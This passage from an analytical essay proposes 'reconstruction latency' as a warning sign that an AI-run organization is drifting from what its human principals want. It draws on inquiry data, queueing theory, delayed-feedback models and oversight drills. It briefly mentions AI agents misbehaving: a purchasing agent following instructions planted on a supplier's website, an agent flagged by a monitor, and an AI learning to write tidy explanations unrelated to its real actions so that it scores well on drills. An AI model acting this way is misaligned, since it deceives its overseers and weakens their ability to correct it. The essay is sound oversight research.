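Four inquiries are too few to decide among five explanations. Breadth and political stakes both increase from the flash crash to Iraq, so the cases can't separate their effects. Some factors may also match the order of length by coincidence. A factor unrelated to length would rank four cases in exact order of length one time in 24, and with five such factors, independent of each other, the chance that at least one would do so is about 19%.

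All four inquiries also finished and published a full account. By contrast, the Detainee Inquiry published only an interim report based on documents. The government postponed it before any hearings because of police investigations, then closed it when the police announced another. A comparison that leaves out inquiries like this, and failures that never had an inquiry, will make institutions look easier to explain than they are.

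Selection also works in the other direction, because the averages include many unusually difficult cases. The Institute for Government notes that campaigners often seek a British inquiry as a last resort, after other investigations have failed to provide answers. If a hospital explains a mistake to a patient's family within a week, nobody sets up an inquiry, so the averages leave out that case.

The National Audit Office's sample has its own bias, because the office chose two inquiries from each of the five departments that had sponsored the most. This left out three Northern Ireland inquiries that cost about £30 million, £33 million and £46 million, while the most expensive inquiry in the sample cost £25 million.

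The AI incidents are a selected group too. They are known because Hugging Face noticed a break-in, Anthropic searched its old logs, and the companies then published what they found. An incident nobody has noticed has no reconstruction time yet, so it can't lengthen the average. The published accounts also leave most of the human decisions unexplained, and the Columbia board and the Iraq Inquiry spent much of their time on questions of that kind.

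## Reconstruction time as a sign that an AI-run organization has drifted

People can correct an organization only after they find out what it has been doing. If an AI-run organization's decisions take longer and longer to explain, its human principals may be losing control of it. The growing delay might be a warning sign before the damage is obvious.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people might not understand how a machine had performed a task until long after it had finished, when their criticism could no longer prevent harm.

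### Similar proposals

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, come closest to proposing this indicator in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They want AI companies to report a "time-to-review-and-patch", the total time from an agent's action to an automatic monitor's flag, then to a human review, and then to a fix. If a surge of flags made the total longer, governments could treat that as an alarm. OpenAI has disclosed these times for one incident. Its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended about two and a half hours after that.

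*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) suggests that companies report how long they take to discover defects in research done by AI, and how common the defects are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors choose a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work.

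These measures overlap with reconstruction latency but aren't the same. OpenAI's staff could stop the misbehaving run without knowing why the agent had misbehaved, so a problem can be fixed long before it is explained. Discovering a defect is only the first step in explaining it. A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible understand their work, but not how long an outsider would need to work it out. None of the three proposals treats the time needed to explain ordinary decisions as evidence of drift. That idea is a conjecture that nobody appears to have tested.

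### Days and decisions

Reconstruction latency in days can fall while the situation gets worse. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a day and needs 147 days to explain one of them, the time the flash crash staffs took. It makes 14,700 more decisions in the meantime. The agency then hands its work to AI systems that make 100,000 decisions a day and keep records good enough for investigators to explain any decision in one day. Latency in days has fallen by more than 99%, but latency in decisions, the number made while investigators explain one, has risen almost sevenfold, to 100,000.

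Real figures can be much larger. Pistillo and colleagues infer from Anthropic's reports that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic says that when people review a transcript, they almost always do so within a week, by which time the agents could have produced another 50 to 100 million. Most transcripts presumably contain no consequential decisions.

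The count can also mislead. If a firm buys an identical competitor and runs it separately, its latency in decisions doubles, although neither half has become harder to direct. And 100,000 unrelated choices of envelope matter less than ten decisions that each rely on the one before. A better count would include only the later decisions that depend on the same rule or model as the unexplained one. In an AI-run organization this could be most of them, because copies of a single model may do most of the work and share its faults. Different people in a human agency are less likely to make the same mistakes.

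### Little's law

Investigators usually have several cases open at once. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) explains a theorem about queues, which states that the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each spends there. If an organization opens ten cases a day and each takes five days, an average of 50 are open at any time.

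Latency in decisions is the same calculation applied to everything an organization does. If the agency in the first example opened a case on every decision, 14,700 decisions would still be unexplained on a typical day.

Little's law holds regardless of the order in which people handle the items or how much the times vary. Little and Graves give the example of a maternity ward with five births a day, where 90% of mothers stay two days and the other 10% have complications and stay seven on average. The mean stay is 2.5 days, so the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average. The mothers with complications account for 28% of the time spent in beds. Reconstruction times are probably at least as uneven, with a few hard cases taking much of the effort.

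Little's law is most useful here as a check on reported times. Suppose an organization says it explains cases in five days on average, but it opens ten cases a day and the number still open stays at 400. The true average must be 40 days. Staff most likely averaged only the cases they had finished, while the hard ones were still waiting.

The law assumes steady conditions. If investigators open ten cases a day and close eight, the backlog grows by 200 cases in 100 days. An incident could also create a backlog overnight. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people review about 50 transcripts a week. Clearing those flags would take 100 weeks. They accept that reviewers would probably speed up in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

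### Correcting an organization on old information

Delay can weaken control even if an accurate explanation always arrives eventually. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* uses the example of a shower. Hot water takes time to travel along the pipe, so an impatient bather keeps turning the knob and gets scalded.

The simplest mathematical model of this has one quantity, x, which here is the distance between what the organization does and what its principals want. They correct it at a rate k, using information that is T days old:

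x′(t) = −k · x(t − T)

The left side is how fast the error is changing today. The right side is the error as it was T days ago, multiplied by k, with a minus sign because people work to reduce the error. If k is 0.1 per day, each day they remove a tenth of the error they can see.

Suppose an AI system at a grants agency has for some time been approving 10 percentage points more applications than ministers want. Each day, ministers correct the approval rate by a tenth of the error they see (k = 0.1), but their information is 20 days old. For the first 20 days they see an error of 10 points, so they lower the rate by one point a day. The true error reaches zero on day 10, but ministers can't see this and keep lowering the rate, so by day 20 the system is approving 10 points too few. The shortfall grows to 15 points on day 30, and then the system swings the other way, to about 21 points too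 many around day 68. With a five-day delay, the approval rate would have overshot by less than half a point.

The outcome depends on k multiplied by T, which is 2 in the version with the 20-day delay. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possibilities:

| k × T | What happens to the error | Delay, if k is 0.1 per day | k, if the delay is 147 days |
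|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 (1/e) | Shrinks steadily | Up to 3.7 days | Up to 0.0025 per day |
| 0.37 to 1.57 (π/2) | Swings back and forth, less each time | 3.7 to 15.7 days | 0.0025 to 0.011 per day |
| Above 1.57 | Swings grow | Over 15.7 days | Above 0.011 per day |

People who remove 10% of the visible error each day therefore need information less than about 16 days old. If their information is 147 days old, they can safely remove only about 1% a day. Even with no delay, halving an error at that rate would take about 65 days.

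The limit of π/2 is the value of kT at which swings in the error neither shrink nor grow, so the error follows a steady wave, x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωT). A cosine shifted by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match at every moment only if ωT = π/2 and ω = k, which gives kT = π/2.

Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto (2026), in *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots*, reach the same limit for roots that start to correct their direction about two hours after they tilt. They also show that one full swing lasts about four delays, which would be eight hours for the roots and about 19 months for an organization with a delay of 147 days. People could mistake half of a swing that long for a lasting trend. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds the same limit in a model of authorities who control an epidemic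 using late data. If people stay infectious for ten days on average, the data must be less than about 16 days old.

If decisions also keep drifting from what the principals want by r points a day, the error settles where correction balances drift, at r/k. Because k can't exceed π/(2T), the settled error can't be smaller than about 0.64rT. If every decision adds the same small amount of drift, r is that amount multiplied by decision tempo. The smallest error that people can maintain is then about 0.64 times the drift per decision times the latency measured in decisions.

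The best argument for counting latency in decisions is probably that an agency can explain its decisions sooner and still drift further. If each decision adds 0.001 points of drift, an agency that makes 100 decisions a day and explains them after 147 days could hold its error to about 9 points at best. An agency that makes 100,000 a day and explains them after one day could hold it to about 64. These figures assume the strongest correction the delay allows. In practice both agencies would need to correct more gently, because at exactly that limit the error would keep swinging back and forth.

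The model leaves out much of what managers do. It assumes that one number can describe the error, that people correct in proportion to it, and that they ignore their earlier corrections. Real managers remember last month's order and can wait for it to take effect. They would also push harder if an error persisted. And they can act before they have an explanation, as the exchanges did when they introduced trading pauses after the flash crash. T should therefore be the age of the information people act on, which may be much less than the time a full reconstruction takes. The model also assumes that the late information is correct.

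The assumption of a fixed delay matters less. According to *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a loop whose delays vary around an average is at least as stable as one with a fixed delay of that length. The 16-day figure illustrates how delay limits control, but no organization should adopt it as a safety limit.

### Reconstruction drills

Disasters are too rare and unusual to provide regular measurements. An organization could instead schedule reconstruction drills, in which investigators explain ordinary past decisions.

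Each month, an independent person would draw 20 decisions at random from the organization's log, a fixed number from each type of work. Nobody would know in advance which ones. Bodkin and colleagues also want short notice for their audits, so that people can't cram. Two teams would then explain every decision without talking to each other, and neither would include anyone who had made or supervised it. The teams' size and tools would stay the same from month to month.

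Each team would separately record how long it took to reconstruct the events, the cause and the reasons. After 30 days it would stop and mark whatever was missing as unexplained.

The share of decisions that teams never explain is as important as the times. Suppose teams explain 19 of 20 decisions in spring, taking six days on average, and 12 of 20 in autumn, taking four. The average fell only because it no longer includes the hard cases. Organizers could avoid this by reporting a median for all 20 decisions and counting each unexplained one as longer than 30 days.

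Organizers should include some cases with known answers. For example, they could secretly instruct a purchasing agent to favour one supplier and see whether the teams find the instruction. Pistillo and colleagues point to similar tests in other fields. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the testers know but don't disclose. Organizers can check whether the two teams agree in every case, but agreement is weaker evidence because both teams can make the same mistake.

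With AI systems, organizers can also test an explanation by asking for a prediction. If a team thinks an agent rejected a supplier because of late deliveries, the team should be able to say what the agent would have done had the deliveries been on time. Organizers can then rerun the agent with on-time deliveries to check.

Bodkin and colleagues calculated that 17 randomly chosen audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. The number rises to 44 if a tenth would fail and 90 if a twentieth would. Measuring a change is harder. If the unexplained share of decisions doubled from 5% to 10%, a monthly drill of 20 decisions would find two unexplained ones on average instead of one, but it would find two or more in 26% of months even if nothing had changed. Over a year, the drills would cover 240 decisions and find about 24 unexplained ones instead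 of 12, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

If each team spent five working days on a case, 240 cases a year would take about 11 full-time people. A large company could afford this, but a business the size of the shop Luna runs could not.

### Other reasons for long times

Public inquiries are slow largely because they have to be fair and because governments argue over what they may publish. Their length is therefore a poor measure of how opaque an institution is and a bad baseline for an AI-run organization. Drills avoid most of these delays because they need no hearings, right of reply or public report. Some delay would remain wherever people feared blame, so drills would need the rule that Bodkin and colleagues want for audits, under which a failure has no effect on anyone's performance review.

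Drill times could also rise for reasons other than drift, such as harder work, a badly designed new record system or fewer investigators. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that research staff numbers at AI companies can change because of funding, the job market or a new strategy. Keeping the teams the same size controls for the number of investigators but not their skill, which organizers could check by giving this year's teams some of last year's cases. If the old cases take as long as before and the new ones take longer, the organization or its records have changed.

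A longer reconstruction time would not show whether the organization had drifted or had taken on harder work. Principals might not care which, because they would miss drift in an organization they can't follow, even if they can't follow it for innocent reasons. But then a longer time would be evidence that principals were less able to detect drift, which is a weaker claim than that drift had occurred.

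A more direct test would be to show principals a sample of decisions and ask whether they approve. Organizations should do this anyway, and a regular sample might have alerted the owners of Luna's shop to the months of leniency sooner. But people can't judge a decision properly until they know the reason for it. A contract with a new supplier may look sensible until someone finds that the agent chose the supplier because its website contained instructions addressed to AI systems. Drills would provide these explanations, and the drill times would show how out of date the principals' approval was.

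### Quick explanations that are wrong

A short reconstruction time would be worthless if the team had accepted the first plausible explanation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a particular fault.

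*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a more serious example, from AI-assisted targeting in an active conflict. Officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, which would score very well on review time, but they mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified people.

Organizers should therefore publish how often teams got the known answers right. A team that solves 18 of 20 planted cases in six days is doing better than one that solves 11 in two days. But planted cases may be easier than real ones, as they were in one collection of artificial agent failures. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably be better than everyday performance.

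If developers rewarded an AI-run organization for short drill times, it might learn to write tidy explanations that had little to do with what it did. Developers should therefore keep drill results out of training, and teams should check written reasoning against reruns wherever they can.

### When AI systems do the explaining

AI investigators could make reconstruction much faster even as people understood less. AI agents already did most of the reading in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, saved no significant time.

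Their own evidence comes from code reviews at 224 organizations with open-source AI projects. Among code changes with no sign of AI use, people reviewed about 80% in both early 2024 and 2026, but the number of comments they made per thousand lines fell to 46% of its earlier level. For changes that did show AI use, it was down to 36% of that same level. Someone who counted only whether a review had taken place would have missed most of this decline. The figures suggest that reviewers are paying less attention but don't prove it, since they might also comment less because the code is better.

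*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation". People come to trust the system too much, tire of approving its requests and may eventually lose the skills to check it. This can happen long before anything visibly fails.

Organizers of drills could record one time for teams that use AI to analyse the evidence and another, on a smaller set of cases, for teams that don't. Banning AI entirely would be unrealistic, since nobody could read millions of pages of transcripts without it. After each drill, members of both teams would answer questions about their findings without help, as in a comprehension audit. If the AI-assisted times fell and people's answers got worse, the shorter times would be misleading. The comparison will become harder as cases grow, because eventually teams without AI may not finish any of the larger ones.

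An AI-run organization may also have better records than a ministry. Agents' logs usually show what each one did and when, and agents do not retire before a hearing. Comparing reconstruction times between the two kinds of organization would therefore reveal little about drift, and an AI-run organization should be compared only with its own past. Good logs mainly speed up the reconstruction of events, so an average that combines the time spent on events and reasons could improve while the reasons became harder to find.

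### Would the warning come in time?

Engineers have tested a similar warning on drones. As a controlled system gets closer to instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement looks more like the one before. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the propeller blades of small four-rotor drones and measured how closely successive rotor speeds matched over 247 flights.

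The similarity rose with blade damage and began rising before the drone's flying looked any different. At 10% damage the drone still followed its path closely, at 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and near 30% it did so consistently. But a reading at 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 15% damage it was higher 76% of the time. If drill times behaved similarly, the first signs of drift would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

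Van Beers and colleagues also say that their signal needs a baseline from normal operation, so a system already near its limit may fail before the signal changes much. An organization that began drills after three years of drift would have the same problem. The signal also does not show how close the failure is or what is causing it. The parallel is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that organizations become slower to explain as their principals lose control, the way a damaged drone becomes slower to recover.

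A drill with a 30-day limit can't help with fast incidents. Pistillo and colleagues worry about delays of a couple of hours, and for those, organizations need monitors that can stop an agent immediately. The drills suit changes that build up over months or years, like NASA's growing acceptance of foam loss.

### Results that would support or discredit the indicator

Researchers could test whether reconstruction time is a sign of drift by using simulated firms run by AI agents. They would introduce gradual drift into some firms, let others grow without it, and have teams run reconstruction drills on both without knowing which firms had drifted.

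Drill times would be a useful indicator if they usually rose in the drifting firms before customers, accountants or owners noticed anything wrong, and rose less often in firms that had only grown or taken on harder work. The evidence would be stronger if the time to find reasons rose while the time to establish events stayed the same, because poorer records would probably lengthen both.

False alarms would limit what principals could do with the result. Suppose that 10 of 100 organizations drift in a year, and that drill times rise in 8 of those and in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31%, would come from organizations that had drifted, compared with 10% of all organizations. An alarm would therefore justify a closer investigation but not a shutdown.

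Reconstruction time would fail as an indicator if drifting and healthy firms had similar times, or if the times rose only after complaints and losses had revealed the problem. It would be misleading if drift often made decisions quicker to explain. A purchasing system that had settled on a simple wrong aim, such as buying everything from one supplier, might be easy to explain, and its owners could take the short times as reassurance.
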